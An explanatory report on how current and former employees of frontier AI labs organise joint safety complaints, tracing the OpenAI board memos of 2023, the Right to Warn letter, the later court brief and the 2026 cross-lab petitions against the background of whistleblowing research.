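# How employees of AI labs are recruited into groups that report safety concerns

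## What is a safety-reporting coalition?

A safety-reporting coalition is a group of two or more current or former employees of an AI company who raise a safety concern together, inside or outside the company. Since 2023, such groups have formed among staff at the companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their concerns range from contracts that keep employees silent to the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems.

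Employees can also report alone. In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". But The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted a colleague who told a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who responded with a joint letter to the company's safety leadership. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do.

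Coxon had no co-signatories, though many people silently agreed with him. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, but only after he had raised them.

### Whistleblowing, inside and outside

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) contains the definition of whistleblowing that researchers use most. It defines whistleblowers as current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act. In this account, whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they have to rely on informal power.

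The word "illegitimate" is difficult to apply to AI labs. Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber and call a practice legitimate if members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to engage in it. This definition leaves the judgement to the observer and excludes employees who merely suggest improvements to something they dislike. Even with the same facts, an engineer who thinks a week of safety testing was too short is offering a suggestion, while a colleague who thinks the company had no right to release the model after a week is blowing the whistle.

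Much of what worries AI lab employees is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recalls that the thirteen signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A workable definition for AI labs therefore has to include danger as well as wrongdoing, so whistleblowing here means an insider's disclosure of either one to someone who may be able to act on it.

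Employees can report a concern internally, to managers, a hotline or the board, or externally, to a regulator, a legislator, the press or the public. Scholars disagree about whether internal reports count as whistleblowing. Some reserve the term for complaints that leave the organisation. Others, Near and Miceli note, accept any complaint that goes beyond the immediate supervisor, because it already challenges the chain of command. Near and Miceli left the question open because nobody had yet compared people who report internally with those who report externally.

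Internal reporting often turns into external reporting. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes the usual route: an organisation punishes or discourages people who speak up inside, the bad practice gets worse, and eventually someone goes to the press or a government agency. The corporate case studies that Near and Miceli reviewed show the same pattern. Most of the whistleblowers saw themselves as loyal employees, tried to warn management, and went outside only after they were rebuffed and punished. These cases come from ordinary companies in the 1970s and early 1980s, so they apply to AI labs only by analogy.

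### The forms a joint report takes

In the most private form, several employees send a memo setting out their evidence to the board, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. Outsiders may never learn that the memo existed.

A regulatory complaint goes to an agency with legal powers. In July 2024, a letter to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, drew attention to a complaint that OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from speaking about the risks of its technology. The letter represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. US Senator Chuck Grassley, who obtained a copy and raised the matter with OpenAI, wrote of "these whistleblowers". The plural may be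 only a manner of speaking, and the public record does not show whether a coalition or one person with a lawyer made the complaint.

Employees can also file a brief in a lawsuit between other parties, to give the judge information that neither side has supplied. These briefs are normally public and name the people who file them. In an open letter, organisers publish a text, collect signatures and hope that executives, lawmakers or journalists respond. This doesn't require a lawsuit or a regulator with jurisdiction.

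Unlike all of these, a standing staff organisation outlasts any single complaint. The Irish Times describes one, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers act collectively. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post promoting such organising, presents the coalition as already supporting interested employees and looking into other models for doing more. Even if such an organisation never reports anything itself, it can introduce people to one another, which makes the next memo or letter easier to organise.

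### Disclosing a fact and stating an opinion

*Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* sets beside Near and Miceli's definition a stricter one, which limits whistleblowing to the "voluntary release of non-public information" as a moral protest outside normal channels. The stricter definition suggests testing any letter from AI staff by whether readers learn something about the company that outsiders could not have known.

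Most of the large open letters do not meet the definition of whistleblowing. More than 1,100 employees signed Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 petition that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and that the company publicly backed the text. A whistleblower, by definition, lacks the authority that a chief executive has. The petition was a collective statement of opinion. It gave the public new information about how many insiders were willing to put their names to this view, but it revealed no hidden practice at any company.

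The distinction matters for recruitment because joining a disclosure requires more of a person than signing a statement of opinion. A signatory needs an opinion and some courage. Someone who joins a disclosure also needs evidence, or at least trust in a colleague who has it, and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Findings about whistleblowers therefore apply poorly to people who sign petitions.

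Public debate conflates the two. After the October dismissals, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers", and Common Dreams used the quote as its headline. OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information and, reportedly, of passing it to an outside safety organisation. Balesni wrote on X that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. On the strict definition, "whistleblowers" fits better if OpenAI's accusation is true than if Balesni's denial is. The joint letter consists largely of recommendations, and OpenAI said it agreed with them.

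### Why employees act together, and the danger it adds

The most obvious reason to join a coalition is corroboration. Near and Miceli expect people to hold back when they have not seen the wrongdoing directly or are unsure that it was wrong, and in a large lab hardly anyone sees a whole decision. For example, one employee may have run the safety test while another knows that managers had set the launch date beforehand, and neither knows both facts until they talk.

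A group is also harder to discredit. Management can attribute a lone complaint to resentment or to the complainant's own conduct. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. It would be difficult to make a personal accusation of that sort against all ten people who signed the same memo. Group members also share the blame, since no single member wrote every line.

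A coalition can also give its members bargaining power. An organisation has less freedom to punish someone it cannot easily replace, and Astral Codex Ten extends this argument to groups, saying that a lab willing to lose one elite researcher would think hard before losing dozens at once. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is some evidence that they are hard to replace. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. She also reports that executives were adapting to a wider political backlash, so the decision cannot be credited to the researchers alone. A handful of researchers also has less bargaining power than dozens, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week.

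Each new member makes the group's plan more likely to leak, and one member's carelessness can expose the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 5% chance of letting the plan slip, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 14% with three members and about 40% with ten. A newspaper obtained private remarks that Anthropic employees had made about Coxon in a staff group chat. Companies also search for sources. Astral Codex Ten warns that they count how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, and that they match outside disclosures to employees who made the same complaint internally.

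### Free riders, exit and voice, risk and cost

If a coalition persuades a lab to test its models more carefully, everyone benefits, including the colleagues who kept their heads down. Economists call this the free-rider problem: each person does best if others do the work and take the blame, and if everybody reasons that way, nothing happens. In its simplest form, an employee joins only if

Δp × B > c + r

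where B is the value the employee places on success, Δp is how much their own joining raises the chance of it, c is the cost of taking part and r is the expected harm. For the 1,101st signatory of a petition Δp is close to zero. For the second person to back a lone complaint it may be large, because that person turns an allegation into a corroborated one, but r is then at its highest as well. The formula leaves out people who act because they think it right whatever the odds, and safety researchers who chose their field out of conviction may include a good many of them.

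An employee who doesn't join a coalition can still leave the company or try to change it by speaking up. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "exit" and "voice", and Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. Coxon left and spoke up at the same time. Employees who leave no longer have to fear dismissal, but they lose access to new information and daily contact with people they might recruit. Leaving still puts pressure on the company. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs are afraid of their staff concluding that they work for "the bad guys", because hiring and keeping talent would then become harder. If he is right, employees who stay have more influence when they speak up because they could leave.

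The terms c (cost) and r (risk) are separate because an action can be high in one and low in the other. The sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied the volunteers of the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights campaign in Mississippi, defined the cost of activism as the time, money and effort it takes, and its risk as the "anticipated dangers", whether legal, social, physical or financial. Signing a public letter takes a minute but could end a career, while organising a staff reading group takes months of evenings and may endanger nobody. Risk also depends on what people expect to happen. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

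Far fewer people take part in activism when it is risky. *High- and Low-Risk Activism* (Gundelach and Toubøl, 2019) surveyed 2,283 participants in Denmark's refugee solidarity movement. Half had signed petitions, 5% had taken part in civil disobedience and 2% had hidden refugees from the authorities. People who did more low-risk activities also tended to do more high-risk ones, but the strongest predictors differed. For high-risk activities, they were earlier activism and a feeling of responsibility for refugees. By analogy, knowing which lab employees signed a petition is a poor guide to which of them would join a complaint to a regulator.

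### Differential recruitment, and the evidence for it

Sociologists use the term "differential recruitment" for the question of why some people who share a concern join a collective action and others do not. Gundelach and Toubøl explain that researchers later widened the term to include which activities people take up once they have joined. Explaining why people join requires information about those who did not. This is difficult to get at AI labs, because an employee who did not sign a letter may have disagreed with it, been afraid to sign, or never been asked.

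No published study appears to compare joiners and non-joiners at an AI lab. Three kinds of evidence have to stand in for one.

Lab cases are the most direct evidence. They are documented in letters, court papers, employees' posts and press reports, which are fairly reliable on what happened and who signed, but much less reliable on motives. Only a few employees talk to reporters, and they are self-selected. The Irish Times, for example, drew on a dozen employees across several companies. The parties also contradict each other. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed still disagree about the reason for the firings.

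Surveys can reach people who saw apparent wrongdoing and kept quiet, so they can be compared with those who reported it. The lab cases lack this comparison. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations, and found that observers were more likely to report when they had convincing evidence and the wrongdoing was serious. But the data are four decades old, rely largely on self-reports, and concern individual decisions to report rather than decisions to join a group.

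Studies of other movements directly examine how people join, and their measurements of friendship, past activism and risk are better than anything available for AI companies. But the movements they cover differ greatly from a coalition inside a lab. Gundelach and Toubøl found their respondents through Facebook, among people already close to a movement that anyone could join. A lab coalition recruits from a few thousand highly paid specialists, many bound by confidentiality agreements, whose employer may be able to see which documents they open. Findings from other movements are therefore best treated as hypotheses to check against the lab cases.

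## How did the first groups form at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025?

In autumn 2023, two of OpenAI's most senior executives took complaints about their chief executive, Sam Altman, to the company's board. Little of this would be public if Elon Musk hadn't sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable goals. His lawyers questioned the people involved under oath, and many of their messages entered the record at the trial in spring 2026. The evidence in this section comes entirely from cases at labs, not from surveys. The witnesses were recalling events from roughly two years earlier or more, and the most important witness, Ilya Sutskever, still had a financial interest in the company.

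### The memos to the board

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he did not call this "planning" because it had not been feasible (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession.

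Sutskever then approached Helen Toner, a director who did not work at the company. Toner testified that the firing began with that conversation, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Sutskever said he had dealt with her "not too frequently" that year, so he probably chose her because she was on the board, not because they were friends. After further discussions, the outside directors asked him for proof. He thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo, though it may have come from D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley together. He remembered someone asking whether he had screenshots.

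He got most or all of them from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had already tried complaining to Altman himself. In a list of grievances from September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, Murati wrote that constant panic over projects and people "generates chaos and churn" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

Sutskever turned the material into a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. RTÉ reports that he told the jury he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors, but in the deposition he described collecting screenshots after they asked. Both accounts may be true, but it is unclear how much of the case he had built before the board requested it.

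Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions with the board "disappear". Sutskever thought he had probably shown the final text to Murati, and he was sure he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI.

This secrecy weakened the evidence. In the memo, Sutskever named several colleagues whose experience supported his case, and he suggested that the directors speak to some of them. When questioned later, he said he had not approached any of the colleagues he was asked about because "It didn't occur to me." In one passage, he alleged that Altman had been dishonest about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review, relying on Murati's account of what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought. Sutskever never checked with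 Kwon, and he testified that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He had seen some of the other episodes himself, but the directors heard from two executives whose written evidence came largely from one of them, which is much weaker corroboration than two independent accounts.

It is debatable whether this was a safety-reporting coalition. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". McCauley described broader concerns, testifying, according to Piedmont Exedra, that the board worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about what senior leaders were telling it, and that it doubted it could trust him. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive says cannot check whether he is handling safety properly, so the complaint was at least partly about safety.

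On 16 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They had not secured her public support. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner described Murati as waiting to see which way the wind blew and said she "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

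### The staff letter of November 2023

Within days, more than 750 employees had signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. Murati's name came first. Early on Monday 20 November, less than four days after the directors signed the dismissal, she texted a Microsoft executive that Sutskever had signed the letter too.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, mentions 95% staff support for the letter. With 750 signatures, that would imply a workforce of about 790. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* says only that the "vast majority" threatened to leave.

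Sutskever's group had involved five people over several weeks or months. The letter spread much faster, partly because its supporters could be open about it. Hundreds of employees posted hearts on social media in support of Altman, and many repeated the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so undecided employees could see what their colleagues were doing. McCauley said the directors had also heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, but Murati's messages show that Altman was involved with the letter during the crisis. In an overnight exchange of 78 texts, he asked her whether it was time to send it to the board.

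Signing was also financially safer than it looked, and for most employees it was probably less risky than refusing. They were threatening to resign, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire all of them. If the threat worked, they would keep their equity in OpenAI, which was valued at $90 billion. Platformer points out that this equity stood to be worth millions of dollars to them.

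Leopold Aschenbrenner refused to sign the letter. He worked on Superalignment, the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to thezvi's summary of his account, he agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement, and he felt pressure to sign. OpenAI fired him the following spring, for reasons that it said included leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the company told him the deciding factor was a memo about weak security that he had shared with the board. He also says he was questioned about his conduct during the board crisis in interviews before he was fired. This is Aschenbrenner's version, though thezvi had found no denial from OpenAI more than a week after he gave it.

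If employees expected this sort of treatment, some of them will have signed to protect themselves, and thezvi concludes that we can therefore learn little from the 95% figure about what they believed. Social scientists call it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to state a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private. This reading is plausible, and the obvious candidates are Murati and Sutskever, who both signed a letter against a decision they had helped to bring about. But Sutskever may have meant it. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and that he did not think it would serve OpenAI's mission to let the company collapse, as the executives said it would without Altman. Many junior employees may have signed just because they liked Altman or wanted the money. Nobody appears to have asked the signers in private, so the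 number of reluctant signatures is unknown.

### The exit agreements and the people who contacted Kokotajlo

The next group began with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for two years on governance and safety, mainly on forecasting. According to a New York Times report that thezvi quotes, he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Altman claimed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change and left in April 2024.

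When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause and made clear that he would otherwise lose his vested equity within 60 days. He refused after discussing it with his wife. The equity made up about 85% of the family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. His first public posts about leaving did not mention any of this. He confirmed the refusal on 11 May in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and the comment went viral. On 17 May Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements.

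Piper revealed that employees who signed also promised not to mention that the agreement existed. This made it very difficult for former employees to find one another, because someone who regretted signing could not complain about it to an old colleague who might have signed too. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Kokotajlo could talk about the agreement because he had not signed it. Even after OpenAI began releasing people from their agreements, Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, asked the company's permission before disclosing that he had been under one.

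Employees also stayed silent for reasons other than the threat to their equity. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, signed an exit agreement but recalled that financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought researchers were under stronger pressure from their ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a lab can make life harder for them and their collaborators, and their own wish to remain neutral experts.

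After the Vox article, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo his services for free. "Various people were reaching out to me," Kokotajlo later said on a podcast, and Gazetteer SF reports that he referred those who felt as he did to Lessig. This is the clearest description of recruitment in the OpenAI record. Sympathisers identified themselves to Kokotajlo, so he did not have to guess who they were or risk approaching the wrong colleague. He could offer them a lawyer, with whom they could work out in confidence what they could safely say before they committed to anything.

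AIWI notes that little is publicly known about how the coalition formed, except that Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021. No public account describes who asked the other signatories or how many people said no. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, which repeats the New York Times report, describes a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees who had "rallied in recent days". Eleven people from OpenAI signed the letter, so two may have joined late or kept away from the reporters. The coalition formed quickly, as the letter was published only 18 days after the Vox article.

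### The Right to Warn letter

The group published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024 with thirteen signatures.

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The named signatories from OpenAI were Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. The other two named signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Most of the seven had worked on AI safety. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter without signing it.

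No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name. The only current employee of any company who did was Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team. He said that he had no particular complaint about his present or former employers and wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. An OpenAI employee who signed by name would have been criticising their own employer, which was at the centre of the scandal. Former employees still faced some risk, which may be why two of them stayed anonymous. According to thezvi, CNBC had reported that in at least two share sales OpenAI capped former employees at $2 million each and allowed current ones $10 million, so the company still had some control over when former employees could turn their equity into cash.

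None of the five people involved in the 2023 memos is among the named signatories. A non-disparagement clause may explain the absence of Sutskever, who left OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI released former employees from these clauses unless the clause also bound the company, and Piper listed Sutskever among those with such a mutual agreement.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

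1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which they can also take concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
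4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to this last demand in particular. He said he cared about the risks of advanced AI and wanted some whistleblower protection, but he thought the letter would allow safety staff to disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions even though they knew she might delay the launch. According to thezvi, Saunders and Ziegler argued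 that the purpose was to get companies to create a procedure that people would use. It isn't known whether anyone asked Achiam to sign, but his objection shows that people who share a coalition's concern and have nothing to fear can still stay out because they disagree with its demands.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate is crucial", but its statement did not commit the company to any of the four principles. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, it also pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. Google did not comment.

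The letter contained no revelations about either company. Platformer found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The letter itself barely qualifies as whistleblowing under the strict definition. The signatories could fairly reply that the agreements they were complaining about stopped them from saying more. But the lack of detail may also have made it easier for people to join, because nobody had to supply evidence.

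More people asked for legal help after the letter came out. Lessig's clients rose from ten to fifteen in the week or so after he wrote about the case for CNN. Gazetteer describes all fifteen as former OpenAI employees. If that is right, at least eight of them had not signed the letter, because only seven former employees had. They may have come forward too late to sign, or wanted a lawyer's protection without joining a public campaign.

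### From the SEC complaint to the court brief of 2025

The July 2024 complaint to the SEC concerned the same contracts as the letter's first demand. AIWI attributes it to "OpenAI whistleblowers", but nobody has published their names. They may have been Right to Warn signatories or clients of Lessig, which would fit the subject and timing, but this is a guess, because any of the hundreds of other people who had signed the agreements could have complained. Five US senators wrote to Altman afterwards, and no action by the SEC has become public.

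The people who used their own names are easier to trace. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose bill SB 1047 would have regulated the most powerful AI models. They told him that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024). Saunders testified before the US Senate the following month.

In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, again represented by Lessig, asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Less than two weeks later, former employees and outside experts published Not For Private Gain, an open letter to the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. They opposed the company's plan to restructure its business, warning that it would remove key safeguards and endanger the company's founding mission. Hilton and Kokotajlo, who had signed Right to Warn, took part in both actions,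 as did Steven Adler, who had not been among its named signatories. Hinton and Russell, two of the three people who had endorsed Right to Warn in 2024, signed the new letter.

By this point, a former employee who wanted to start a new project could find people who had done it before, a lawyer who knew the contracts, and well-known scientists willing to support it publicly. It is unclear how many people took part in more than one project, because the anonymous signatories of 2024 may have later joined under their own names or not taken part again.

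OpenAI also created more potential recruits by closing safety teams. Rosie Campbell testified at the Musk trial that the company told her in late 2024 it was dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of more advanced AI. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

### What changed at OpenAI

The 2023 memos contributed to Altman's dismissal, but he returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, so the directors had doubts before they heard from either executive. The executives' group had too little support among staff to make the dismissal last.

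OpenAI's most concrete concession came in May 2024, before Right to Warn existed. The company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the Vox article, and the next day Altman promised that it would not take back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provisions, but Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and began releasing former employees from them. These changes resulted mostly from Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting, not from the thirteen signatories acting as a group.

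The hotline and safety committee that OpenAI mentioned in its reply also predate the letter. Anthropic said it had been removing similar clauses from its severance agreements since 1 June, three days before the letter was published, so it may have been reacting to the scandal at OpenAI but not to the letter.

OpenAI did publish its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, four months after the letter. This fits the signatories' demands better, but the company said it had long had the policy, so the only change may have been that outsiders could read it. AIWI doubts that its promises against retaliation are legally binding. AIWI also credits the affair with influencing later whistleblower bills. That seems plausible for the federal bill Senator Grassley introduced in 2025, since he had questioned OpenAI about its agreements the year before, but California's SB 1047 already contained whistleblower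 provisions.

The effect of the 2025 brief and letter is even harder to separate from other pressures. OpenAI recapitalised that year while Musk was suing over its move toward for-profit status, so the former employees were at most one of several influences on its new structure.

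## How did hundreds of employees of rival labs come to speak together in 2026?

Apart from the staff letter of November 2023, the groups that formed around OpenAI up to 2025 were small, and almost everyone who joined one under their own name had already left the company. In 2026, hundreds of current employees began signing public statements alongside employees of rival labs. They did so in February over military uses of AI, and in July over the speed of AI research. In September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, employees of several labs spoke out individually.

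The evidence comes from signature lists, public posts and interviews with reporters in lab cases. No survey of the signers seems to exist, so there is little evidence of their motives beyond what some of them chose to write.

### We Will Not Be Divided

In early 2026, the US military was pressing AI companies to loosen their restrictions on military use of their systems. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", in effect a warning against buying from it. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed an open letter, We Will Not Be Divided, urging both companies to resist.

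The letter's title refers to a weakness of protest inside a single company. If only Google's or only OpenAI's staff had objected, their managers could have replied that the other company would take the contract anyway. That reply is harder to give when employees of both companies have signed the same text, although a third company could still accept the military's terms. Anthropic had already refused those terms, so its employees had nothing to ask of it, which is probably why the letter came from Google and OpenAI staff.

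People outside the two companies organised the letter and kept its demand narrow, so that employees could sign without an opinion on whether AI might escape human control. The organisers checked that signers worked where they claimed to, let them withhold their names from the public, and deleted the data of those who stayed anonymous. Employees had to trust the organisers only until the deletion, after which nobody could leak the data or hand it to an employer. It also helped that the organisers were outsiders, since neither company could dismiss them or search their work accounts.

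The signers were still taking a risk. They were asking their employers to reject terms the employers were reportedly negotiating, which gave management a reason to be annoyed with them. The petition that followed in July gave management much less reason to be annoyed.

### A petition with one request

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement published on 28 July 2026, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of building their successors, and progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

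It is unclear who started the petition. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report, mentions support from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, but does not identify who first proposed the text. Sam Altman told reporters the day after the petition's launch that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name but that the organisers thought it would be "cooler" to list the pseudonym.

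The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's success to three drafting choices. The drafters asked for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene, or had no settled view on whether AI might kill everyone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes him as saying they were still concerned about how the technology was advancing.

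People with very different views signed the petition, as the comments some of them left on its site show. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, wrote that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and that he was signing so that any such attempt would at least be well planned. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal", given that nobody knows how to control them.

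People on both sides of the 2024 disagreement over the Right to Warn letter signed Pacing the Frontier. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had publicly criticized the letter over the disclosure of confidential information, which the new petition did not mention. He signed the petition, adding that he hoped the resulting tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Three of the seven people who had openly signed Right to Warn also signed: Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler. Saunders and Ziegler were by then working at Anthropic.

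The statement had many signers but committed each of them to very little. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, welcomed it as progress but accused its drafters of "softpedaling". He thought the opening, about realising AI's potential, made a grave danger sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Thezvi also preferred that version, but believed that far fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He is probably right, since many commenters expressed reservations about even the milder text, but nobody tested the alternative.

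### Who signed, and who withheld their name

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the full list of signatories, made on launch day by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 (23.5%) did not. The anonymous signatories still gave their employer, so readers can calculate the anonymous share at each company.

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Signatories as share of workforce |
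|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | not available |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | not available |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% | not available |

The workforce shares use headcounts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the day of the launch and that thezvi reprints: 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. These counts are rough because LinkedIn includes anyone who says they work at a company. The true share of DeepMind staff must be lower than 1.9%, because the signatories gave their employer as Google and some of them, including a security executive at Google Cloud, work outside DeepMind.

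Anthropic employees supplied 47% of the signatures, although its workforce was roughly half the size of OpenAI's. The people Anthropic hires may be more concerned about AI risk, but the organisers may also have had better contacts there, or the chief executive's signature may have encouraged others. The list doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. Support extended beyond research, since Anthropic's signatories included recruiters and account executives. Thezvi nevertheless thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, because far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed.

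About 96% of the people in the three workforces that Trask counted did not sign. At OpenAI about 3% of staff signed in July 2026, even though the company supported the petition and signing took a minute. In November 2023, when their jobs and equity were apparently at stake, some 95% of OpenAI staff reportedly signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Many people must have disagreed with the 2026 petition, been too busy to sign, or never heard of it before the launch, so a missing signature is very weak evidence of fear.

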